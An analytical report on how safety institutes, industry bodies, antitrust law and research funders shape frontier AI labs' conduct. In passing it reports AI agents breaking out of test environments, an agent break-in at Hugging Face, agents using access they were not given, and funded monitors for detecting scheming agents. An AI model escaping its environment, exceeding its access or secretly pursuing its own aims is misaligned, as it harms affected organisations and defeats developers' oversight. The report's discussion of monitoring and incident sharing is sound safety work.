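Staff moves between institutes and labs could help or harm testing. A tester who hopes for a job at a lab has a reason to go easy on it, but may also want to impress it by finding a flaw that its own engineers missed. A former lab employee knows where to look for problems, but may share the lab's view of which ones matter. Testers who leave for a lab can take an institute's standards with them, but they leave the institute with fewer skilled people.

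Rules can deal with the most direct conflicts of interest. An institute can require new staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keep them from testing a former employer's models for a time, and make staff who leave wait before joining a lab. But there are only a handful of leading labs, so a tester who has to avoid one misses a large part of the work. Strict rules could also put off the people an institute most needs, who can already earn more in a lab.

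Burns's dismissal adds a political risk. If the Washington Post's account is right, the White House treated his work at Anthropic as a reason to remove him, before anyone could judge how he would handle a test of his old employer. His replacement, Fall, came from government science and universities. An institute can look for leaders there, but most researchers who have built the most advanced models work at the labs. Any of them offered the job now has to consider whether a quarrel between their former employer and the president could get them dismissed within days.

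## What have the bodies that labs fund together achieved?

The labs' joint bodies have produced shared definitions, technical reports, a confidential channel for warnings and a set of safety benchmarks. No public record appears to show, with dates, that a lab changed how it built or released a model because one of these bodies asked it to. Two proposals from 2026 are more ambitious. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want their own standards body but do not appear to have launched it by early December. An alliance that includes the chip maker Nvidia has drafted plans for an exchange of incident reports.

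The table shows how far the evidence for each body reaches along the chain of contact, policy, conduct and endurance.

| Body | What it asks of companies | Furthest link the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Fees, frontier models and a "strong commitment" to safety | Policy, for members that wrote their safety frameworks late |
| Partnership on AI | Case studies from companies that back its guidance on synthetic media | Conduct, on the companies' own word |
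| MLCommons | Testing under common rules | Contact |
| The three labs' planned standards body | Undecided | None yet |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Confidential incident reports, under a draft | None yet |
| China's AI industry alliance | Signed safety commitments | Policy |

### What companies can do together

A joint body can write a common template for documents such as safety frameworks. If every lab defines its terms the same way, outsiders can see what a lab has left out. But the members have to agree on the template, so it may contain only what the least willing member will accept.

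A body can also set conditions for membership, but these influence a company only as much as it would mind being left out. Shared benchmarks influence companies through customers, journalists and officials, who can react to published scores.

Confidential warnings probably offer the most benefit, since a trick that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on another's. But each lab would like to receive warnings without giving any. Suppose six labs each find one flaw that also affects the other five. A lab loses 1 by writing up its flaw and gains 0.5 from each warning it receives. If all six share, each gains 2.5 from the others' warnings and ends up 1.5 better off. A lab that keeps quiet while the others share ends up 2.5 better off. If all six keep quiet for this reason, none of them gains anything.

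The body can solve this by cutting off members that never contribute, because staying silent is then worth 0 and sharing is worth 1.5. So even a voluntary exchange works better if someone tracks contributions and is willing to exclude members.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum's four founders in 2024. In 2026 the Forum's website listed workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear dangers, on security, and on safety frameworks.

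In March 2025 the member companies signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let people defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members have good reason to keep these exchanges confidential, since a published jailbreak would help attackers before the other labs could block it.

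However, the Forum does not appear to publish even totals for the warnings its members share. Each year it could report how many warnings members sent, how many led to a fix, and how long a typical fix took, without describing any flaws. Those figures would be evidence of what members do. The exchange may still be useful, since a confidential channel would leave few public traces even if it worked well, but without public cases outsiders have no grounds for giving the Forum credit.

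During 2025 the Forum also published technical reports on how labs assess dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds, build safeguards and use outside assessors. The reports mostly describe members' emerging practices. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, so a member could agree with the reports without changing what it does.

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Forum's brief on what such frameworks should contain came out in November 2024, so those three labs cannot have got the idea from it. The brief may well have helped Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which published their frameworks in February 2025, but they had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish by then. The Forum probably had more influence on what these companies wrote than on their decision to write a framework.

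Labs also learn from each other without any joint body. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Amodei is praising his own company's strategy, but competition for staff is a plausible reason for labs to copy one another.

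In 2025, Anthropic planned to share a nuclear-misuse classifier through the Forum. If another lab had built a similar classifier and credited the Forum, that would be a dated example of the Forum influencing a lab's conduct, but no lab appears to have said it did this.

The Forum has no fines, and each member sits on the board that would decide any action against it. Its entry conditions are also much more precise about capability than about safety. Anyone can check a company's models against benchmarks, but there is no similar measure of a "strong commitment" to safety, so a company that cut its safety team would fail the conditions only if its fellow members said so.

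### The Partnership on AI, and why Access Now left

The Partnership on AI has a wider membership than the Forum, so its advice reflects more interests. In 2019 it published a report on the software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and warned against relying on it to decide who should be in jail. The report criticized courts and the software's suppliers, while the best-known companies in the Partnership were in other businesses.

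Its later guidance concerns its members more directly. In 2023 it published a set of practices for releasing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on. A developer selects the type of model and release and receives a list of suggested practices. The guidance is more useful than a general statement of principles because an engineer can compare it with a launch plan, but nobody checks whether engineers do so.

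The Partnership asks more of the companies that support its framework on synthetic media (images, audio and video that AI has made or altered). It launched the framework in February 2023, with OpenAI, Adobe, TikTok and the BBC among the first supporters. They agreed to write case studies of how they applied it, and the Partnership began publishing these in 2024. OpenAI's case study is about labelling images made with DALL-E, its image generator.

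These case studies describe what companies did, which the Forum's publications do not. But the companies chose the cases and wrote the accounts. OpenAI would probably have labelled its images without the Partnership, though the Partnership may have influenced the details. OpenAI had promised the White House in July 2023 that it would work on ways to mark AI-generated content, and the technical standard it used came from a different industry coalition.

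Access Now, an international group that campaigns for digital rights, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020. It said it had learned from other members but had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw a shrinking role for groups like itself. The two organisations also differed on policy, since Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance.

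This testimony is useful because Access Now had taken part and had no commercial reason to defend or attack the companies. But as a campaigning group, it may have expected more than a body that worked by consensus could deliver. Membership gave it contact with the companies, and when it left, it judged that this contact had achieved nothing.

Facial recognition offers a way to check that judgment. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law regulated it. All three had helped to found the Partnership. They acted within four days of one another, and within weeks of the start of the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Those protests explain the timing much better than the Partnership's work does.

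In the Partnership's defence, company staff may absorb ideas from years of meetings and use them in a crisis. This effect is hard to detect and impossible to rule out. It would be easier to believe if a former company employee described a meeting in which the Partnership's guidance changed a decision.

### Benchmarks from MLCommons

In December 2024, MLCommons released AILuminate, a benchmark that outsiders can check. It measures how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to prompts about twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. Version 1.0 has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps hidden so that companies cannot simply train their models on the answers.

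There are five grades, from Poor to Excellent. A system is graded Excellent only if fewer than 0.1 per cent of its answers break the rules, which is fewer than 12 out of 12,000. The other grades depend on how it compares with a reference system built from small, openly available models. If 240 of the reference system's answers break the rules, a system with fewer than half as many, or under 120, is Very Good. Good extends to one and a half times the reference, or 360, and Fair to three times, or 720. Anything worse is Poor.

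A model with a Very Good grade could therefore still have answered 100 hazardous prompts badly. The grade shows that a model did better than the reference, and the buyer has to decide whether that is good enough. The test also uses single messages, so it gives a buyer little information about how a model would handle a determined attacker or whether an agent would break out of its test environment. The labs' most serious problems in 2026 involved agents breaking out in this way.

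MLPerf, the MLCommons benchmark for computing speed, suggests that scores can change engineers' behaviour. Companies that submit results must follow detailed rules, competitors inspect entries before publication, and MLCommons can reject those that break the rules. Chip makers take part, and tune their software to score well, because buyers of expensive hardware read the results. A safety grade would have the same effect if customers cared about it as much as they care about speed. It would also tempt labs to prepare for the test and neglect hazards it doesn't cover.

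Because of that temptation, a researcher could measure the benchmark's influence by comparing a lab's progress on the twelve hazards with its progress on similar hazards that the benchmark omits. If the lab improved equally on both, AILuminate probably made no difference. Faster progress on the twelve would suggest that the lab's engineers were paying attention to the benchmark. Until somebody does this, a published grade is evidence only that a lab had contact with MLCommons, and it isn't evidence of contact if MLCommons tested the model without the developer's involvement.

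### The three labs' planned standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. He expected industry to provide most of the money because the body would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

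Hassabis wanted government backing and suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering a similar body that month, an independent regulator with industry input.

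The government's version then stalled. The most detailed account, Li Jia's Chinese-language *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation* (2026), relays reporting by the technology news site The Information. The White House had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

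OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The name and most of the details come from unnamed sources. The authority still seems to be only a plan. None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch since the report, and Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article from 2 December, lists the labs' main steps on oversight since September without mentioning a new body.

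Li describes four proposed tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how labs should carry out promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted the authority to add to its work, but the two bodies' roles could overlap.

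The authority's governance was also unsettled. People under discussion for the leading posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano. Christiano would bring experience from the American institute, but Li also lists him as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls one of the companies the authority would assess. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

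The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. US law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency reviews its rules. The labs' authority would have no such law behind it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found that the plan set out no enforcement powers. Without them, a founding lab that disliked a finding could ignore it or leave.

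Certifying auditors could give the authority some influence if insurers, large customers or governments accepted reports only from auditors on its list. But Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies will probably have chosen their auditors before the authority can certify any.

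If each lab paid for its own assessments, it could threaten to switch assessors after a bad result. A fixed levy on all members would weaken that threat, although three companies would still supply most of the budget.

### Too weak, or too strong?

Some critics expect the authority to be too lenient with its founders. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, compares AI self-regulation with the oversight initiatives that Meta began around 2018. She argues that these seemed intended mainly to hold off government scrutiny, and that jury trials later revealed Meta had been concealing evidence of harm to children and teenagers. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts self-regulatory bodies in a narrow role but not as a substitute for public oversight.

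Others fear that the authority will be hard on the founders' competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Li reports similar worries among developers of open models, who may have little say in the standards. The working group did not expect to assess Meta or most open-model developers at first, but the rules could cover their models if those became capable enough.

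These two complaints can both be true, since a body could go easy on three founders that fund it and still shut out smaller developers. Board seats for outsiders would help with both problems, as would a published capability threshold that applied to every developer, including the founders.

Zuckerberg objects to the idea of industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. This approach avoids a cartel but leaves every lab with the incentives of the two-lab game, in which labs gain by being careless.

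In Li's account, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new body. The Forum's tasks already included standards and best practice. If the authority only repeated that work, its launch would be adoption for show.

The founders do not claim that a voluntary body would be enough. In November Amodei called for legislation requiring audits and evaluators embedded in the labs. According to a repost by Ya Libnan, he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan regulatory capture, arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs and small developers cannot. His point about costs would apply equally to a private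 authority if customers came to expect its certificate.

Labs also continue to cooperate in lighter ways. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes a reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, where executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped launch a set of accountability principles, including that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

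### How much cooperation competition law allows

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Labs that warn each other about a jailbreak are unlikely to break this law, but labs that agree to delay model releases might.

In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar question in a statement on sharing information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement treats well-designed exchanges of technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It doesn't give the same assurance about sharing prices, output or strategic plans, so it is little help with an agreement on the pace of development. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that competition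 law might prevent a joint pause even if the labs could verify it.

Amodei ran into this problem when he proposed in September that labs in democratic countries should coordinate on safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he conceded that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Other chief executives publicly endorsed his essay. AI users in Florida and California then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The filing doesn't establish that the claims have merit, but it does show that merely agreeing in public can expose companies to expensive litigation.

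Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition. Jonathan Kanter, who led antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department under Biden, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it.

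Antitrust law may leave the labs more freedom to collaborate than they use. Miller, a lawyer, makes this point about collective safety work in general in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. The department also has a review process that lets companies describe a planned collaboration and ask whether the department would object.

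On the other side, the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, has asked the agencies for clearer guidance on joint standards and safety testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that fear of competition law may keep rivals from examining unreleased ones.

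Commercial secrecy would produce the same result, since no lab wants a competitor to study its next product. To separate the explanations, the labs could ask the Justice Department to review a plan for testing unreleased models. If the department approved the plan and the labs still did not go ahead, that would show the law was not the main obstacle.

The legal limits leave joint bodies with weaker tools, such as shared tests and warnings. These are like the help worth 0.5 in the two-lab game, which was too little to change a lab's decision. A coordinated delay would do more, but it is the form of cooperation lawyers are most likely to advise against.

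### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, began as a response to the incidents of summer 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Six days later, about two dozen companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had more than 120 members when it published the SAFE proposal on 4 August. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance.

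Companies would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaving agents and near misses. The alliance would analyse the reports, notify anyone affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* lists independent governance among the draft's principles, so that no single supplier could control the findings. The drafters want shared learning rather than blame or enforcement.

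Near misses may be the most valuable part. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that when an agent uses access it should not have had, there is often no software flaw to patch, so the usual warning systems have nothing to publish. An agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails leaves even less public evidence, though the same behaviour might succeed at another company.

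The draft calls for "timely" notification of affected organisations. This would be easier to check with a deadline in hours, such as the 72 that New York's RAISE Act will allow for reporting critical incidents. Legal risk is a bigger problem. The exchange would leave companies' existing legal and contractual duties in place, and an industry group cannot promise that a report will never appear in a lawsuit. A cautious lawyer might tell a company to report only what it has to disclose anyway, leaving out near misses.

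The value of a warning also depends on whether recipients act on it. AISI's agents began acting against real targets four days after OpenAI's public disclosure, when AISI had not yet changed its set-up. An exchange would do more good if it asked members to confirm, by a fixed date, that they had checked their systems for each reported problem. Those confirmations would also be the first evidence that SAFE had affected anyone's conduct.

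SAFE could influence the labs only if they took part. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, had contributed software to the alliance by August, but the companies whose agents caused the summer's best-known incidents had not joined. Those companies already had the Forum's private channel, and the victim of the Hugging Face attack belonged to the alliance. The labs might understandably prefer to discuss their failures with one another.

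### China's safety commitments

China's industry alliances are much closer to the state. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance has its secretariat in a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In December 2024 the alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and be more open about risks. The alliance expanded the text in 2025.

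The promises resemble those that Western labs made at Seoul, but Chinese companies make them in a different legal setting. Since August 2023, many companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their services and pass a security assessment before launch, and the assessors examine political content closely. A company that neglected its commitments would be neglecting an alliance whose parent ministry has power over the company's business. In terms of the two-lab game, the expected penalty for carelessness may be well above zero even though the commitments themselves include no penalty.

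This closeness also makes the alliance's influence hard to identify. A Chinese lab that tests a model before release may be obeying the law, pleasing a ministry, keeping its promise or protecting its reputation. The signed text is evidence of policy, but evidence of conduct would have to come from something the law does not already require, such as a company publishing the results of a test for whether its model helps with biological weapons, or postponing a release because of those results.

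## Does paying for research change how labs build AI?

Joint forums and standards bodies ask labs to agree to something, whereas research funds only pay outsiders to study AI safety and hope that labs will use the findings. No lab appears to have said publicly that it changed how it builds or releases a model because of research that one of the main safety funds paid for. This isn't strong evidence against the funds, since most of the money is recent and a lab can use published research without crediting it.

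### Four routes from a grant to a lab

A lab's engineers may adopt a test, monitor or training technique that a funded researcher invents, but somebody inside the lab needs the time and authority to try it. In 2024 the OpenAI Foundation gave the University of California, Berkeley, $950,000 for research on "superalignment", according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). OpenAI used that word to mean controlling AI systems more capable than people. It broke up its superalignment team in May 2024, so the staff most likely to use the Berkeley results had left or changed jobs.

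Grants also train people whom labs may later hire. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes this as a trend among the big developers. Anthropic gives independent researchers money, mentors and computing power, and they usually publish their work. OpenAI offers its fellows a stipend, mentoring and model credits, but no access to its internal systems. When a fellow later joins the lab, it gains a trained researcher, but there is one fewer critic outside it.

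A grant can also let a critic earn a living without working for a lab. When OpenAI wanted outsiders to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, one of the two organisations it brought in was Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, so it did not need OpenAI's money to stay open. But Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the labs increasingly depends on what the labs are worth. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan could not verify this projection. If it comes true, many donors will own shares that could lose value after a damaging report.

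Finally, a funder can attach conditions to its money, but these apply to the researcher. None of the funds described below appears to require anything of the labs that contribute. A fund could easily do so, for example by asking each contributing company to publish a reply to every finished project within six months, stating whether it will use the result and why. The replies would also supply the missing evidence on whether funded research changes how labs build AI.

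### The AI Safety Fund

The labs' AI Safety Fund invited its first grantees to work on ways of evaluating models' abilities and risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024. The fund would pay only for research on already deployed models. Labs therefore don't have to show outsiders unreleased models, but grantees can study a model only after the period when the lab can most easily change it.

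The second round was more open. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who would share over $5 million. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects on detecting engineered biological threats, the cyber risks of AI agents that can operate computers, and whether agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. The list gives only titles, so it is evidence of what the fund paid for but not of what any lab did with the research.

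The closest match between a funded topic and a lab's later conduct involves Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The fund paid Apollo to build monitors that use only an AI agent's behaviour to detect "scheming", meaning that the agent is secretly pursuing its own aims. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other outside assessors. Apollo will put six people inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of their tasks is to judge whether OpenAI would notice a model working against its developers' intentions.

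The fund probably deserves little credit for this. Apollo had tested OpenAI's o1 model for scheming in 2024, a year before the Forum announced the grant, so the two organisations already knew each other. OpenAI also had other reasons to invite assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* points to political pressure after the summer's incidents and quotes the company linking the assessments to the White House accord. The grant may have made Apollo better at assessing models, but no public account appears to connect the funded monitors with the work at OpenAI.

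Labs do adopt outsiders' tests. Anthropic and xAI have both reported scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge and which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio helped create. SecureBio also has a grant from the fund, but for a newer test, on agents and large-scale harm. If a lab reports results from that test in its system card, it will be the first good example of a lab adopting a test the fund paid for.

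### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. The public fund's backers include the British, Canadian and Australian governments' institutes, several foundations and investors, and Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their contributions brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million (about 21 per cent) from OpenAI.

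Researchers anywhere in the world could apply for grants from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *How to apply* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and a team able to deliver. Applicants first sent a short proposal. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving theirs with a "research sponsor" assigned by the project, and a panel independent of the sponsors judged the revised proposals. AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, which protects public money but is hard on small teams without savings.

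The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. If the whole £27 million went to those 60, the average grant was £450,000, and OpenAI's money paid for about a dozen projects that would otherwise not have been funded.

The project announced its first grantees in February 2026, so it is too early to expect labs to have made much use of their results. Some of the funded research is much closer to a lab's daily work than the rest. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Engineers can't easily predict the final weights that today's optimisers will produce. The Stanford method should produce outcomes that follow a known probability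 distribution, which might make it easier to steer training towards safer models. A lab could adopt a new optimiser without redesigning its products. But it would be just as keen to adopt one that merely trained models faster, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety funding had changed its priorities.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is further from commercial practice. Its system has one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. LawZero trains the checker to act as little as possible on its own. A lab that sells agents would have to give up a lot to copy this design.

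OpenAI partly expects a gap between funded research and lab practice. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it argues that labs are best placed to do work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders should explore ideas that may not fit any company's plans. This division of labour is reasonable because the labs' favoured methods might fail, but it also means that much of the funded work will matter to labs only if they change course.

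### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than either fund. Its 26 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth around $130 billion in March 2026, according to Observer. In 2024 it gave away about $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that then administered the AI Safety Fund. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) announced that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health, jobs, communities and "AI resilience".

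Model safety is one part of the resilience programme, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. In June the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants, according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme. The model-safety part started more slowly. In August the foundation was still advertising for a founding grantmaker (*Program Officer, AI Model Safety*), who would recommend to the board grants for independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research.

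One of the foundation's larger grants for resilience gave SecureBio $17.2 million, more than the AI Safety Fund had announced across both its rounds, to detect new pathogens in waste water and nasal swabs. SecureBio aims to cut the time from collecting a sample to a usable warning from fourteen days to three. A faster warning would help if somebody used AI to design a virus, whichever company's model they used. However, this work prepares the public for a lab's failure without requiring the lab to do anything differently.

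The OpenAI Foundation also gives away a lot of money for purposes unrelated to safety. In October 2026 it announced $50 million for 163 community non-profits, which were free to choose any AI product or none (*Supporting Communities*, 2026).

Grants are probably the foundation's weakest means of changing OpenAI's practice, because it also appoints the company's directors. If the foundation's board became convinced that OpenAI should test its models for longer, it could press for that directly. Paul Christiano, formerly of the American institute, joined the board on 9 September 2026. If records of the board's discussions ever become public, they might show whether it influenced any later change in how OpenAI delays or tests its models.

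### Public money with questions attached

British research councils have tried to influence researchers through the terms of a grant. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten argued that scientists should consider the purposes and effects of their work while they can still alter it. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of Britain's computer science, turned their ideas into four instructions:

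- Anticipate: think through what the research could lead to, including uses that nobody intends.
- Reflect: question the motives, assumptions and gaps in knowledge behind the project.
- Engage: discuss these matters with people outside the research team, including the public.
- Act: let the answers change the direction of the work.

The best-documented case comes from climate engineering. A British project called SPICE planned to hang a hose from a balloon one kilometre up and spray a little water, as a first step towards putting particles in the stratosphere to cool the planet. The councils required an independent panel to review the test against five criteria, including whether the team had tried to understand the public's views. The panel wanted the team to do more work on this and on the project's wider implications, so the test did not go ahead in autumn 2011 as planned. The team cancelled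 it the following year.

The delay is good evidence that the review changed conduct, because its date is known and it followed a decision by outsiders. The cancellation had other causes too, including a patent application by people connected with the project and the lack of any rules for such experiments. Two of the three authors had helped run the review, so their account comes partly from insiders.

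Ordinary grants have less influence. Cecilie Glerup, Sarah Davies and Maja Horst interviewed publicly funded scientists for *'Nothing really responsible goes on here'* (2017) and found that most thought official talk of responsible innovation had little to do with them, though they did feel responsible for sound results and for looking after their staff. Closer contact may have more effect. Erik Fisher, a social scientist who worked alongside engineers in an American nanotechnology laboratory, reported in 2007 that regular questions about their decisions had affected some of their technical choices.

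In 2023 the government's research funder, UK Research and Innovation, applied similar thinking to AI by starting a £31 million programme called Responsible AI UK. About £12 million went to three large projects in 2024, including one on police use of predictive AI and another on helping people without technical training audit AI systems. The programme mostly studies how organisations use AI, so its findings are more likely to reach a police force or a hospital than a team that trains models.

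The councils could hold back the SPICE experiment because its team depended on their funding. The leading labs don't depend on research councils, so the same questions would have little influence there unless governments attached them to something labs want, such as public contracts or computing power. The framework could still reach labs slowly, through graduates who learned to ask its questions at university.

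### The comparison with tobacco

Research money might also help a lab avoid change if it gives funders influence over researchers. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compare large technology companies with the American cigarette makers, who set up a research committee in the 1950s as evidence mounted that smoking caused cancer. They argue that both industries used research money to appear responsible, influence the universities they funded, steer scientists' questions and find friendly academics. At four leading universities, they found that more than half of the computer science professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from big technology companies.

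Tobacco funding was closely linked to what scientists concluded about passive smoking. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the subject. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The industry may have funded researchers who already agreed with it, without changing anybody's mind. Even so, it gained papers it could show to legislators.

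Abdalla and Abdalla measured how common company funding is, not whether it changes the findings of AI research, and companies fund computer scientists for many ordinary reasons, such as recruitment. The tobacco and AI industries also want different things from research. Cigarette makers needed doubt about whether their product was harmful, while several AI labs publish evidence that their own models could be dangerous. An AI lab is more likely to gain by steering attention towards risks it can fix with a new safeguard, and away from questions such as whether it should release a model at all.

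Critics inside the field have raised this worry about their own meetings. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), by Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft, draws on conflict-of-interest concerns in medicine to examine corporate ties at a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In 2021 the conference suspended Google's sponsorship after the company pushed out Timnit Gebru, a co-leader of its AI ethics team, in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. The conference could give up one sponsor more easily than a Google researcher could give up her job.

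Academic AI researchers depend on companies for more than grants. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, found that about 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. Companies built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. Even a professor who takes no company money may therefore need a company's model for her experiments and hope that the company will hire her students.

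Some labs' grants make researchers more dependent on the labs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the lab's own product, to support safety research on models whose weights are public. The credits help small teams but tie their methods to one company's tools.

### What drug trials suggest

Medicine has the best measurements of sponsorship bias. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, pooled studies comparing company-funded research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At that second ratio, if 50 out of 100 other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 company-funded ones would.

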